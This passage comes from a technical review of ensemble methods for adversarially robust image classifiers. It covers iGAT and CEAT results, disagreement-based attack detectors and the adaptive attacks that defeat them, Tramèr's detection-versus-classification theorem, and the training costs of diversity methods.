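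Averaging the predictions of two networks can give the correct label for two images even when each network gets one of them wrong. In Deng and Mu's example, one network gives the correct label a probability of 0.90 on the first image and 0.36 on the second, while the other gives 0.37 and 0.89. The averages are about 0.64 and 0.63, both above 0.5. This works because each network is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong, which the theorem assumes.

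They prove that an ensemble of two has a lower expected error on ambiguous pairs than a single network if each network classifies a given image correctly with a probability p above 0.425. The proof treats a network's results on the two images as independent, although by their own argument a network cannot get both right. The conclusion still holds when this is corrected. If a network can get at most one of the two images right, its expected error is 1 − p and the ensemble's is at most 1 − 3p², so the ensemble's error is lower whenever p is above one third. At p = 0.45, the single network's error is 55% and the ensemble's is at most 39%.

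The proof also assumes that the two networks succeed and fail independently of each other, which the transfer of adversarial inputs between networks puts in doubt. The pairs are naturally similar images, not images that an attacker has perturbed to defeat both networks. The theorem better explains how an ensemble could recover some of the clean accuracy lost in adversarial training than how it could improve robustness.

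### Giving each member the examples it handles best

Deng and Mu's method, interactive global adversarial training (iGAT), fine-tunes an ensemble that another method has already trained:

1. It attacks the whole ensemble with PGD.
2. For each adversarial example, it ranks the members by the probability they give the correct label.
3. It assigns the example to one member at random, with the odds halving at each rank. With eight members, the best one has a 50.2% chance and the worst 0.4%.
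4. It adds a penalty on examples that the ensemble misclassifies, to lower the highest probability that any member gives a wrong label.

Each member specialises in attacks that it already handles relatively well. An ablation with ADP on CIFAR-10 supports this rule for assigning examples. Accuracy under PGD was 46.3% with the rule, 42.6% when the examples went to random members, and 41.3% when the worst member was most likely to receive them. Without the penalty in step 4, it was 42.3%.

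Deng and Mu applied iGAT to four kinds of ensemble, each with eight ResNet-20s, and tested them at ε = 8/255. The ensembles evidently include adversarial training, because ADP and DVERGE would score far lower without it. CLDL is Wang and Liu's method. Synergy-of-experts lets the most confident member answer alone, but here the members' outputs were averaged in every case. The table shows CIFAR-10 accuracy before and after iGAT, as the mean of five runs.

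| Ensemble | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADP | 82.1 → 85.0 | 39.6 → 46.3 | 35.5 → 40.4 |
| DVERGE | 85.1 → 85.5 | 41.4 → 42.5 | 39.2 → 39.5 |
| CLDL | 84.2 → 85.1 | 45.3 → 45.5 | 37.0 → 37.1 |
| Synergy-of-experts | 82.2 → 81.1 | 38.5 → 40.6 | 32.7 → 34.5 |

The advertised improvement of "up to 17%" is the relative increase for ADP, whose accuracy under PGD rose by 6.6 points. DVERGE and CLDL gained 0.3 points or less under AutoAttack. On CIFAR-100, AutoAttack accuracy rose from 17.3% to 18.6% for DVERGE and fell from 15.5% to 14.4% for CLDL.

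Deng and Mu compare iGAT with a single adversarially trained ResNet-18, not with eight ResNet-20s that have had only adversarial training. Under PGD, iGAT with ADP kept 46.3% accuracy and the ResNet-18 kept 38.3%, though the ensemble is only about a fifth of the ResNet-18's size. This baseline was probably poorly trained, since Zhang and colleagues' adversarially trained ResNet-18 kept 51.0% under 20-step PGD at the same perturbation budget. Yang and colleagues' eight adversarially trained ResNet-20s, with no diversity term, kept 48.9% at the marginally smaller budget of 0.03. iGAT has better clean accuracy than that ensemble (85.0% against 79.4%), but there is no sign that it is more robust.

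### Training on the images that split the other members

Collaborative ensemble adversarial training (CEAT), from Li and colleagues, trains each member of an ensemble with more weight on images about which the other members disagree. In an ensemble of three, member a decides the result when one of the other two, b and c, is right about an image and the other is wrong. If b and c are both right or both wrong, a usually cannot change the result.

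It attacks the whole ensemble and trains each member on the result, with two additional terms. One keeps a's prediction on the attacked image x̃ close to its prediction on the clean image x:

$$\mu\,e^{\mu\,|h_b(\tilde x)-h_c(\tilde x)|}\,\big|f_a(\tilde x)-f_a(x)\big|^2$$

Here h_b and h_c are the probabilities that b and c assign to the correct label. With μ = 5, the exponential is 1 when the two are equal and about 33 when one is 0.9 and the other 0.2. The second term is similar, with weight λ, and pulls a's prediction on the clean image towards the correct label. Raising λ favours clean accuracy and raising μ favours robustness.

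Li and colleagues trained three ResNet-20s on CIFAR-10. With λ = 1 and μ = 5, CEAT kept 51.8% accuracy under AutoAttack at ε = 0.031, and its clean accuracy was 85.7%. The best of six earlier methods in the comparison kept 47.7%, with 81.2% clean accuracy. Their ablation compares CEAT with the same three networks without the added terms, under 20-step PGD:

| Added to adversarial training | Clean | PGD |
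|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85.5 | 56.4 |
| Attacked-image term, no weighting by disagreement | 83.1 | 59.7 |
| Attacked-image term, weighted | 84.0 | 60.5 |
| Both terms, no weighting | 85.3 | 58.4 |
| Both terms, weighted (CEAT) | 85.7 | 59.3 |

CEAT gains 2.9 points over adversarial training alone, but about 2.1 of those come from terms that would work just as well on a single network. Weighting by disagreement, which is how the members collaborate, adds the other 0.8 or so.

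In this experiment, an ensemble was more robust without diversity penalties. Plain adversarial training (first row) kept 56.4% accuracy under PGD, more than any of the earlier ensemble methods in the comparison, including DVERGE (48.7%), LAFED (49.2%) and TRS (45.7%). Li and colleagues also added CEAT's terms to each of these methods. All of them improved under AutoAttack, with ADP rising from 36.1% to 43.0%, but none came within three points of CEAT by itself. Other differences in training may have hurt the diversity methods, such as whether attacks targeted each member or the whole ensemble.

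The absolute numbers should be read with some caution. In Yang and colleagues' test, three plain adversarially trained ResNet-20s kept 48.2% accuracy under attack, with clean accuracy more than eight points lower than in Li and colleagues' test. Five jointly trained ResNet-18s, each nearly forty times the size of a ResNet-20, kept 51.7% in Zhang and colleagues' test, which also used 20-step PGD at practically the same perturbation budget. It is unclear why much smaller networks would do better than these ResNet-18s. Li and colleagues do not give an AutoAttack score for their baseline.

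### How the ensembles compare on a common test

AutoAttack is the closest thing to a common scale. RobustBench, a public benchmark of robust classifiers, uses it as the standard test and accepts stronger or adaptive attacks as a supplement. Results for the same method still vary widely between research groups under AutoAttack. Adversarially trained DVERGE scored 39.2% with eight members in Deng and Mu's experiments, but 44.3% with only three in Li and colleagues' experiments. TRS scored 9.1% in Deng and Mu's experiments and 39.1% in Li and colleagues', probably because only Li and colleagues combined it with adversarial training. Most improvements attributed to new ensemble methods are smaller than these differences, so only comparisons within one experiment are informative.

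A larger single network can also match or beat these ensembles. Zhang and colleagues trained a WideResNet-34-10 with their new loss and a method that perturbs the network's parameters as well as the images. It reached 54.7% accuracy under AutoAttack at ε = 8/255 and 85.0% on clean images. CEAT's best ensembles, one with four members and one with three of different depths, reached about 53%. The WideResNet is far larger than either ensemble, so its lead may simply be due to greater capacity. Yang and colleagues attribute the trade-off between robustness and diversity to limited capacity.

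## Does disagreement between members reliably reveal an attack?

Even the most robust ensembles described so far misclassify nearly half of attacked images at the usual perturbation budget. But an ensemble can refuse to label an image and raise an alarm if its members disagree about it.

### Outvoting and rejecting

Majority voting, which Kariyappa and Qureshi rely on, works only if most members resist the attack, whereas rejecting inputs on which members disagree requires only one to resist. Suppose an attack makes two of three members classify a frog as a deer while the third still classifies it correctly. A majority vote returns "deer", but a system that rejects every split vote returns no label, so the attack fails. To succeed against that system, the attacker has to make all three members predict the same wrong label.

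The linear approximation gives a rough estimate of how much rejecting inputs on which members disagree helps. If three members have equally long gradients at right angles, fooling two of them takes a perturbation √2 (1.41) times as long as fooling one, and fooling all three takes √3 (1.73) times as long. Rejection forces the attacker to fool all three instead of two, which takes a perturbation about 22% longer, but the system also gives no answer for any clean image on which the members disagree.

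### Scores, thresholds and error rates

A detector turns disagreement into a number and rejects images whose score passes a threshold. The simplest score is the vote split, the share of members that vote against the winning label. Votes discard the members' confidence, so other scores compare their probabilities. One is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the members' average entropy:

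$$\mathrm{JSD}=H(\bar F)-\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}H(F^k)$$

If one member gives two labels probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and another gives them 0.1 and 0.9, the averaged prediction has an entropy of 0.69 and each member's prediction has an entropy of 0.33, so the divergence is 0.37. If both members give each label 0.5, the averaged prediction is the same, but the divergence is zero because the members agree, even though both are unsure. ADP's determinant, which measures the angles between the members' wrong-label predictions, can also serve as a score.

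The *true positive rate* is the share of attacked images a detector flags, and the *false positive rate* is the share of clean images it flags. A looser threshold raises both. The ROC curve plots one against the other for every threshold. The area under it (AUC) is the probability that a random attacked image gets a more suspicious score than a random clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

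Two detectors with the same AUC can catch very different shares of attacks at a low false positive rate. If 95% of attacked images score above every clean image and the rest score below every clean image, the AUC is 0.95 and the detector can catch 95% of attacks with no false alarms. If instead 5% of clean images score above every attacked image and the rest score below every attacked image, the AUC is still 0.95, but a detector that may flag only 1% of clean images catches no attacks. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, recommend reporting at least the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 1%.

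### Rare attacks and false alarms

Even a 1% false positive rate may be too high if attacks are rare. Suppose one input in 1,000 is an attack, and a detector catches 90% of attacks and flags 5% of clean images. Out of 100,000 inputs, it catches 90 of the 100 attacks but also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 clean images, so only about 1.8% of its 5,085 alarms are real. Cutting the false positive rate to 1% raises that share to 8.3%, and cutting it to 0.1% raises it to about half. If one input in ten were an attack, two thirds of the original detector's alarms would be real.

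Very low false positive rates are possible when attackers ignore the detector. Wan and Yang (2026), in *VoteAlign*, built a detector for CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Instead of measuring disagreement, it averages three scores computed from CLIP's internal features and raises an alarm only if a separate classifier confirms the result. It flagged 99.97% of successful 40-step PGD attacks on ImageNet at ε = 3/255, and 27 of 100,000 clean images. With one attack per 1,000 inputs, about 79% of its alarms would be real. All the attacks targeted CLIP alone, and none tried to evade the detector.

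### Training members to disagree away from the data

Bagnall, Bunescu and Stewart (2017), in *Training Ensembles to Detect Adversarial Examples*, train members to agree on clean images and to disagree on anything else. As a stand-in for "anything else", they use training images with random noise. The loss for a clean image x and its noisy copy x̃ is

$$\frac1K\sum_k -\log F^k_y(x)\;+\;\lambda\,\frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{j<k}F^j(\tilde x)\cdot F^k(\tilde x)$$

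The second term is the average dot product of two members' probabilities. The product is at least 0.81 if both members give 0.9 to the same label, and at most 0.18 if they give 0.9 to different labels. The penalty applies even when both members are right about the noisy image.

To detect attacks, the ensemble has each member rank the labels, with 0 for the most likely, 1 for the next and so on. The detector adds up the ranks for each label and uses the lowest total as its disagreement score. On CIFAR-10, an ensemble of five small convolutional networks rejected an image if the score was above 5. One disagreeing member may therefore not be enough to trigger a rejection. If four members rank "deer" first and the fifth ranks it sixth (a rank of 5), the total for "deer" is 5 and the ensemble accepts the image.

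The table shows the results on CIFAR-10. The attacks had full access to the ensemble, but all except the last aimed only at its classification loss. The final column, calculated from the published rates, gives the share of all images that the ensemble accepted and misclassified.

| Input | Flagged | Accepted and misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 4.6 | 15.4 |
| Harmless random noise | 39.2 | 9.8 |
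| FGSM | 99.8 | 0.2 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 68.1 | 29.9 |
| DeepFool | 42.6 | 35.2 |
| BIM | 48.8 | 50.2 |
| BIM, also aiming for agreement | 27.1 | 49.4 |

The ensemble blocked FGSM almost completely, but stronger attacks often got through. If one input in 1,000 were a Carlini–Wagner attack, only about 1.5% of the ensemble's alarms would come from actual attacks. The ensemble flagged even fewer images from an "oblivious" version of that attack, which was made without regard to the defence. It caught 6.4% of them and misclassified half of the rest.

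In the last row, the attack includes an extra term that rewards agreement between the members. Detection falls from 48.8% to 27.1%, but the share of errors that get through stays at about half. The term didn't help the attack overall, probably because it rewards agreement on the correct label as much as agreement on a wrong one, so it can pull an image back towards its correct label. When Bagnall and colleagues gave the term more weight, detection fell to 7.9% and accuracy rose to 57.0%. A better attack would push every member towards the same wrong label.

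### Giving members different jobs

Another early detector creates disagreement by training its members on different sets of classes instead of using a penalty. Abbasi and Gagné (2017), in *Robustness to Adversarial Examples through an Ensemble of Specialists*, noticed that FGSM causes images of any one class to be misclassified mostly as a few other classes. For each class, they train one specialist on only the classes that account for at least 80% of these errors, and a second on all the remaining classes, including the original one. Ten classes give 20 specialists, and adding a generalist trained on every class makes 21 members.

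Each pair of specialists splits the ten classes, so exactly ten specialists and the generalist cover each class. If all 11 vote for that class, the ensemble averages only their predictions and is usually confident. If no class gets all 11 votes, the ensemble averages the predictions of all 21 members.

This rule keeps confidence low when even one member dissents. Suppose one of the 11 members that can predict a label gives a different label a higher probability. That member gives the original label a probability of at most 0.5, and the ten specialists that cannot predict the label give it zero. The average for the label is then at most 10.5/21, or 0.5. Abbasi and Gagné found that a rejection threshold of 0.5 works well, and at that threshold the ensemble rejects practically every image on which one of those 11 members dissents.

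The tests used small networks, with three convolutional layers each, and adversarial examples computed on a separate network. The ensemble of specialists had confidence below 0.5 on most of the examples that fooled it, whereas an ensemble of five ordinary networks stayed more confident. The specialists remained confident on clean MNIST images but not on some clean CIFAR-10 images, as one would expect if a mistake by any of 11 members can cause a rejection. *Toward Adversarial Robustness by Diversity in an Ensemble* (2020) extends the idea and reports that white-box attacks succeed considerably less often against specialists than against a single network or an ordinary ensemble.

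### ADP's determinant as an alarm

Pang and colleagues tested whether the determinant that ADP maximises in training could also flag attacks. They used perturbations much larger than in their main tests, large enough to fool the ensemble on nearly every image. They computed the determinant for 1,000 clean and 1,000 attacked CIFAR-10 images, and concluded from the ROC curves that it detects attacks on ADP-trained ensembles.

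ADP training raises the determinant on clean images, so a low value is presumably the sign of an attack. If an attack makes all members confidently predict "deer" for an image of a frog, their wrong-label predictions point in nearly the same direction and the determinant drops to nearly zero. But this calculation leaves out the correct label, "frog", which a detector in use does not know. Pang and colleagues do not say which label they left out in this test. If the detector instead leaves out the predicted label, "deer", it compares only the small probabilities that remain, and these may still point in different directions.

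The test also provides little evidence about subtle attacks or low false positive rates. Even if none of 1,000 clean images raised an alarm, the true false positive rate could still be 0.3%. At that rate, if one input in 1,000 were an attack and the detector caught 90% of attacks, only 23% of alarms would be real. The attacker also did not try to control the determinant, which is a smooth function of the members' outputs and so has a gradient that an attacker could follow.

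### When members disagree about clean images

Members can disagree because an image is blurred, unusual or close to two classes. Bagnall and colleagues' ensemble flagged 39.2% of images with harmless noise, because its training penalises agreement on noisy images.

The same problem occurs when the members are versions of a single network. *Uncertainty Quantification In Surface Landmines and UXO Classification Using MC Dropout* (2025) runs one network repeatedly with random units switched off and measures how much its answers vary. The network classified every clean test image correctly, but its answers still varied noticeably on some of them. They varied more on images attacked with FGSM and PGD, so variation is some evidence of an attack, but difficult clean images can produce it too.

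*Adversarial Deepfake Generation and an Investigation of Purification-Based Adversarial Detection* (2026) trained a classifier to recognise attacks from how the outputs of several deepfake detectors change when the image is slightly modified. The classifier almost always raised a false alarm on clean photographs saved as low-quality JPEGs. Adding compressed images to the training data might fix this, but a designer cannot include every kind of unfamiliar image in advance.

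### When members agree on the wrong label

Disagreement misses an attack when all members make the same mistake. This can happen even if the attacker isn't trying to avoid detection, because an attack that raises one wrong label's average score tends to raise it in several members at once. An attack can also make a model more certain of its predictions. *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025) found this effect in CLIP on most of 16 datasets. CLIP is a single model, but an ensemble whose members all responded this way would raise no alarm.

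An attacker who knows about the detector can try to make the ensemble's members agree on a wrong label. In *Adversarial Example Defenses*, He, Wei and colleagues (2017) attacked Abbasi and Gagné's specialists by choosing a wrong label at random and altering the image so that every member whose classes include that label would predict it. On MNIST, all of these members voted for the wrong label on every image tried, so the ensemble had the highest possible confidence. They did not test the attack on CIFAR-10 because the specialists' accuracy there was so low that even clean images got low confidence.

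The specialists made the attack harder. The perturbations had an average Euclidean length of 2.50, 81% more than for a single network. Some of this increase may have arisen because the attack on the specialists had to produce a chosen label, while any wrong label apparently counted as success against the single network. The average length fell to 1.86 when the chosen label was one that FGSM commonly causes for that class, so the specialists were weakest against the confusions that Abbasi and Gagné had designed them around.

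He et al. also beat a detector called feature squeezing, which compares a network's predictions on an image with its predictions on two simplified copies, one with fewer colours and one smoothed. The detector rejects the image if any two predictions are too far apart. On CIFAR-10, the misclassified images produced by the attack caused less disagreement than the clean originals, with an average distance of 0.168 compared with 0.225.

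Adding more detectors did not help much either. One ensemble combined three existing detectors that look for different signs of an attack, and rejected an image if any of them flagged it. Fooling all three took a perturbation 60% larger than the one needed to fool an unprotected network, but people still could not see it. Examples made to fool one detector also fooled another 18% to 96% of the time, depending on the pair. Separate detectors can therefore share weaknesses, as separate classifiers do.

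### A disagreement score that was harder to beat

Carlini and Wagner examined ten detectors and found a way past every one. The most resistant used disagreement between random versions of one network. It runs the network 30 times with different units switched off and computes

$$U(x)=\frac1R\sum_{r=1}^{R}\lVert F_r(x)\rVert^2-\Big\lVert\frac1R\sum_{r=1}^{R}F_r(x)\Big\rVert^2$$

where F_r(x) is the prediction on run r, and R is the number of runs. The score is zero if all the predictions are identical. It flagged 75% of ordinary Carlini–Wagner attacks on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10.

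Carlini and Wagner's first attack on the score failed, and the detector still caught 60% of the adversarial examples. The attack had combined the classifier and the detector into a single function whose values varied too widely for the search to work well. They then drew several random versions of the network and searched for inputs that all of them would give the same wrong label. This succeeded 98% of the time. The first attack alone would have made the detector look much stronger than it was.

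The successful attack on CIFAR-10 needed perturbations about five times as large, although people still could not see them. Carlini and Wagner explain that the attacker does not know which units will be switched off, so the perturbation has to transfer between random versions of the network. They suggest that such a detector might work if someone could eliminate transfer. Diversity training aims to do this but has only partly succeeded.

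*Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (2025) attacks the uncertainty estimates of models that average over many plausible sets of parameters. Their uncertainty should be low for familiar images and high for unfamiliar ones. At a very large budget of 0.5, an attack nearly removed the difference in uncertainty between MNIST digits and images from an unfamiliar dataset. Raising uncertainty on familiar images was easier than lowering it on unfamiliar ones. An attacker could therefore also try to cause false alarms, for instance to get people to switch the detector off.

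### Recent detectors and adaptive attacks

*Learning to Verify* (2026) warns that a detector may look effective against attacks on the classifier but fail once the attacker includes the detector's score in the attack. For two disagreement-based methods from 2026, researchers have considered attackers who know the defence.

*When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) checks whether a network's decision stays the same on altered copies of an image. For PGD attacks that weren't designed to evade this check, the detection AUC was 0.83 at ε = 2/255, 0.80 at 4/255 and 0.73 at 8/255. The drop suggests that stronger attacks more often make the network give the copies the same wrong label. The network's confidence was much worse at detecting attacks, with an AUC of 0.023 at 8/255, because attacked images nearly always got higher confidence than clean ones.

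An adaptive attacker could avoid detection by making the decision stable, but then fooled the network less often. Bagnall and colleagues' adaptive attack led to a similar trade-off. Such a trade-off may be real, or it may come from a poorly chosen attack loss, as it did in Carlini and Wagner's first attempt. The 2026 work tested only one adaptive loss and does not claim robustness.

*AdROD* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses disagreement to protect a self-driving car's cameras against printed patterns that hide objects such as stop signs. The system generates a new set of object detectors from random noise for every video frame. Real objects under attack and ordinary false detections both tend to get low confidence scores, but they differ in how much those scores vary between detectors. The system uses this variance to recover the hidden objects instead of rejecting the input.

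In the stronger of Wu and colleagues' two attack settings, the attacker knows everything about the system except the random noise. Keeping the noise secret gives the defender an advantage because the attacker cannot compute gradients for the detectors in use. That advantage may not be decisive, since Carlini and Wagner overcame secret randomness by attacking many random versions at once.

*KoALA* (2025) predicts an image's label twice from the same internal features, using a different measure of distance each time, and flags the image if the labels differ. *AMDS* (2026) runs six classifiers on network traffic, including decision trees and neural networks, and treats high variance between their predictions as a sign of attack.

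### Is detection any easier than classification?

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proves that detection's advantage over classification is at most a factor of two in the perturbation budget if computing time is unlimited. Detection seems easier because a detector only has to notice that something is wrong.

Here, a detector is robust on an image at budget ε if it labels the clean image correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every altered version within ε. Anyone with such a detector can build a classifier that is robust at ε/2. The classifier copies the detector's label if the detector accepts the input. Otherwise, it searches all images within ε/2 of the input for one that the detector accepts, and copies that image's label.

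This works because an attacked input is at most ε/2 from the clean image, so the search can always find at least one accepted image, the clean one. Any other image it finds is within ε/2 of the input, so within ε of the clean image. The detector is robust at that distance, so if it accepts the image, it also labels it correctly.

The reverse also holds. A classifier that is robust at ε/2 can be turned into a detector that is robust at ε by rejecting every input that has an image with a different label within ε/2. If the detector accepted an attacked input with a wrong label, every image within ε/2 of that input would have the same wrong label, including the one halfway to the clean image. This cannot happen, because the halfway image is also within ε/2 of the clean image, so the robust classifier labels it correctly. The detector also rejects clean images on which the classifier is not robust,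 so its clean accuracy is only as high as the classifier's robust accuracy.

Tramèr used the result to check the published claims for 14 detectors. Where a paper gave only error rates, he estimated robust accuracy with detection as at least

$$1-(\text{false positive rate}+\text{false negative rate}+\text{clean error})$$

where the false negative rate is the share of attacks that the detector misses. One CIFAR-10 detector claimed 75% at a Euclidean length of 2.9. This implies a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at 1.45, where the best known classifier had 30%. For 12 of the 14 detectors, the claims implied a classifier far better than any known. Most had faced only attacks that ignored the detector, and later attacks broke several of them.

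By the same measure, Bagnall and colleagues' ensemble looks weak, but its result is believable. At ε = 0.03, it misclassified about half of the attacked images without detecting them, so its robust accuracy with detection was at most about 50%. The best CIFAR-10 classifier that Tramèr considered had about 79% robust accuracy at 4/255, which implies that a detector can reach the same accuracy at 8/255, or about 0.03.

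Neither construction is practical in general, because searching every nearby image would take far too long. The theorem therefore does not rule out that efficient detection is easier than efficient classification. Tramèr doubts that this makes the claims made for detectors credible, because the construction needs no extra training data, and he points to evidence that a shortage of data limits robust classifiers more than a shortage of computing power.

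He found some support in defences with mathematically proven guarantees, which do not depend on the strength of an attack. One classifier had a guaranteed accuracy of 39% at a perturbation size of 4/255, and a separately developed detector had 37% at 8/255, close to the predicted factor of two in perturbation size.

The theorem also requires a measure of distance in which the size of two small changes combined never exceeds the sum of their separate sizes. The usual measure for printed patches, the number of neighbouring pixels changed, does not have this property, so the theorem does not apply to attacks like those in *AdROD*.

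## What does diversity training cost, and how does the cost grow?

An ensemble of N networks takes about N times as much computing as one of its members, both to train and to run. Most diversity methods need even more computing during training because they generate attacks, compute second derivatives, or use losses that involve every pair of members.

### The work in one training step

A convenient unit of computation is the *pass*, in which one member processes a batch of images forwards and then backwards to get its gradients. Ordinary training of an ensemble with N members takes N passes per batch, so computation grows roughly in proportion to N. Pang and colleagues timed ordinary training on CIFAR-10 with batches of 32 images. An epoch, one run through the training set, took 204 seconds with five members and 692 seconds with twenty, which is 3.4 times as long for four times as many members.

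Adversarial training adds an attack to every batch. With ten PGD steps, each member makes ten passes to compute the perturbation and one more to learn from it, so an ensemble of N members makes 11N passes per batch. This takes about eleven times the compute of ordinary training for the same ensemble, whatever its size. The compute is the same whether the attack targets each member separately or all of them together.

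GAL needs no inner attack, but its penalty contains the members' input gradients, so each pass takes more computation. Lowering the penalty requires second derivatives, which describe how each input gradient would change if the parameters changed. A ResNet-20 has about 270,000 parameters and a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so the full table of these derivatives would have about 830 million entries per image. Software avoids building this table by keeping the intermediate results of the backward pass that produced the input gradient, then running backwards through that calculation as well. Such a pass typically takes two or three times as much computation as an ordinary one, and more memory. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Deep Ensemble Robustness by Adaptive Sampling in Dropout-Based Simultaneous Training* that gradient penalties add this overhead to every batch.

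An ensemble of N members has N(N−1)/2 pairs, which is 3 pairs for three members and 190 for twenty. GAL compares the input gradients of every pair, but it computes only N gradients per image, because each member's gradient is reused in all of that member's pairs. The comparisons add little computation. With twenty members, the 190 cosines take about 650,000 multiplications per image, while a single ResNet-20 takes about 41 million to classify the image.

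Alam and colleagues reuse gradients in the same way in PARL. This avoids a quadratic overhead, although they call it exponential. Computing both gradients afresh for every pair would take N(N−1) gradients, or 380 for twenty members instead of 20. PARL also needs seven gradients per member rather than one, because it constrains seven layers, so three members need 21. These gradients are shorter calculations, since the gradient of layer 3, for example, runs back through only three layers. One member's seven gradients cover 28 layers in total (1 + 2 + … + 7), compared with 20 for one gradient through the whole network.

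In Yang and colleagues' algorithm, DVERGE distils one set of images per member and reuses it to train all the other members. At ten steps each, the distillations take 10N passes, most of which run only as far as a hidden layer. Each member must then process the images distilled from every other member, which takes N(N−1) further passes and makes the computation per member rise as the ensemble grows.

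TRS could become the most computationally demanding method of all. Computing its loss involves searching near each image for the point where the gradients of two members have the greatest total length. If each pair has a separate search, with six steps through both members, the searches take 6N(N−1) passes, each involving second derivatives. An implementation can avoid this quadratic growth by searching for one point where all the members' gradients are long, which takes 6N passes, although *TRS* defines the loss by pairs.

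ADP adds the least computation. It uses only the members' predictions, which training computes anyway. Calculating its determinant and the matrix inverse needed to differentiate it takes on the order of K³ operations for K members. For twenty members, that is about 8,000 operations, which is negligible next to 41 million multiplications per member.

The table shows how the parts grow. Passes of different kinds take different amounts of time, so the rows are not directly comparable.

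| Work per batch | 3 members | 5 | 8 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, passes | 3 | 5 | 8 | 20 |
| GAL, input gradients | 3 | 5 | 8 | 20 |
| Adversarial training, passes | 33 | 55 | 88 | 220 |
| DVERGE, distillation passes | 30 | 50 | 80 | 200 |
| DVERGE, training passes | 6 | 20 | 56 | 380 |
| TRS, search passes (one search per pair) | 36 | 120 | 336 | 2,280 |

### Memory

Members that train independently can train one after another on a single graphics processor (GPU). A loss that compares members requires them to train together, and the simplest approach is to hold all N in memory along with their intermediate results. Pang and colleagues note that this needs more memory or more machines but no extra computation. When memory is limited, they suggest updating the networks one at a time within each step. They also stop updating any member that has converged, which saves some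 computation near the end of training.

Updating members in turn suits ADP because the member being updated needs only ten probabilities per image from each of the others. It should also work for GAL. The update to member A depends on B's input gradient but not on how B produced it, so training can compute and store all the gradients first, then run the resource-intensive second backward pass for one member at a time. A stored gradient for a batch of 128 images takes about 1.6 megabytes. Computing the gradients in advance adds roughly one ordinary pass per member.

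### Measured training times

Yang and colleagues timed five methods on the same machine. Each trained three ResNet-20s for 200 epochs on a single NVIDIA TITAN XP.

| Training | Hours |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.0 |
| ADP | 2.0 |
| GAL | 7.5 |
| DVERGE | 10.5 |
| Adversarial | 11.5 |

Counting passes predicts the last figure well, since eleven times the ordinary training time would be 11 hours. For DVERGE, the same method predicts 12 hours if every distillation step runs through the whole network, and a little over 7 hours if each step runs through half of it on average. The 10.5-hour figure is therefore plausible.

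GAL is slower than its second derivatives alone would explain. Part of the reason may be that it also trains on noisy copies of the images. If each image has one noisy copy, the data doubles, and with passes that take two or three times as long as ordinary ones, training would take four to six hours. The remaining time may be due to how the method was programmed.

DVERGE's small advantage in training time over adversarial training may not be real. Yang and colleagues start DVERGE from an ordinary ensemble already trained for 200 epochs. If the 10.5 hours cover only the 200 epochs that follow, the whole procedure takes 11.5 hours, the same as adversarial training.

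Any advantage DVERGE has over adversarial training in training time should also disappear as members are added. If distillation takes the same time per member at every ensemble size, and the number of training passes grows as N(N−1), then scaling up from the measured times, DVERGE would be slower with five or more members. An ensemble of eight would take about 41 hours with DVERGE and 31 with adversarial training, and an ensemble of twenty would take about 183 and 77 hours.

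### Why do the figures for ADP disagree?

In that comparison, ADP doubled the training time. Pang and colleagues had reported an increase of only about 10%, from 204 to 227 seconds per epoch with five members and from 692 to 744 with twenty.

ADP added a similar amount of time per epoch in both experiments. It added about 18 seconds in the later one (one hour over 200 epochs) and 23 seconds in the original, with five members. This overhead looks larger in the later experiment because ordinary training took only about 6 seconds per member, compared with 41 in the original.

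Batch size probably explains some of this difference. The original timings used batches of 32 images, although the same team trained its CIFAR-10 ensembles with batches of 64. GPUs are inefficient on small batches, which slows ordinary training and makes ADP's share of the total time smaller. The hardware and software may also have differed. The later experiment also used a different optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into parameter updates, for each method. Ordinary training used stochastic gradient descent with momentum, while ADP used Adam, which does more arithmetic per parameter, but the effect should be slight for networks this small.

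Between five and twenty members, the time that ADP added a little more than doubled, from 23 to 52 seconds, while K³ increased 64-fold. Most of the overhead must therefore come from something other than the determinant's K³ growth, such as the fixed time needed to start many small calculations on a GPU.

The timing with twenty members is also of limited use, because ADP's determinant is always zero on CIFAR-10 with ten or more members. It does show that the computation would be practical on a dataset with more classes.

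### Cheaper ways to separate members

LOTOS avoids most of the extra work because its penalty compares the members' weights and does not use the training images. At each step, every constrained layer processes N−1 additional vectors, which are the most sensitive directions of the same layer in the other members. The routine that caps each layer's strength has already computed these directions. With three members, each constrained layer processes two vectors in addition to a full batch of images. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues measured the following times on an NVIDIA A40 GPU, in seconds per epoch. DLA is a larger network whose layers combine features from several depths.

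| Training | Three ResNet-18s | Three DLAs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 33 | 63 |
| Cap only | 75 | 155 |
| LOTOS | 79 | 165 |
| TRS | 158 | 326 |
| Adversarial | 313 | 759 |
| Adversarial with cap | 479 | 943 |
| Adversarial with LOTOS | 485 | 949 |

The orthogonality penalty adds only about 6% to the capped ensemble's training time, but the cap itself more than doubles the time of ordinary training. The paper calls the overhead "negligible", which is true of the penalty but not of the whole method. The number of pairwise terms grows with the square of N, but constraining only the first layer worked about as well as constraining every layer and should keep the penalty's overhead low in larger ensembles.

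For the ResNet-18s, adding LOTOS to adversarial training improves accuracy too little to justify the extra training time. The combination took 55% longer than adversarial training alone and raised accuracy under transferred attacks from 60.1% to 61.7%, with the cap alone accounting for half of that gain. The difference is not much larger than the variation between runs. For the DLAs, the combination took 25% longer and raised accuracy from 59.6% to 62.7%, and the cap again accounted for about half of the gain.

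TRS took 4.8 times as long as ordinary training on the A40, which is less than expected. Each of its six search steps follows the gradient of a gradient's length and should take at least as long as an ordinary pass, so a factor of seven or more would be likely. In the original experiments, an epoch of TRS took about nine times as long as one of GAL, which is several times slower than ordinary training. The version timed on the A40 may have searched less thoroughly than the published method, which would also help explain why TRS improved robustness so little in the LOTOS experiments.

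Wu, Huang and colleagues get rid of second derivatives by using dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training. Their method works on the last fully connected layer:
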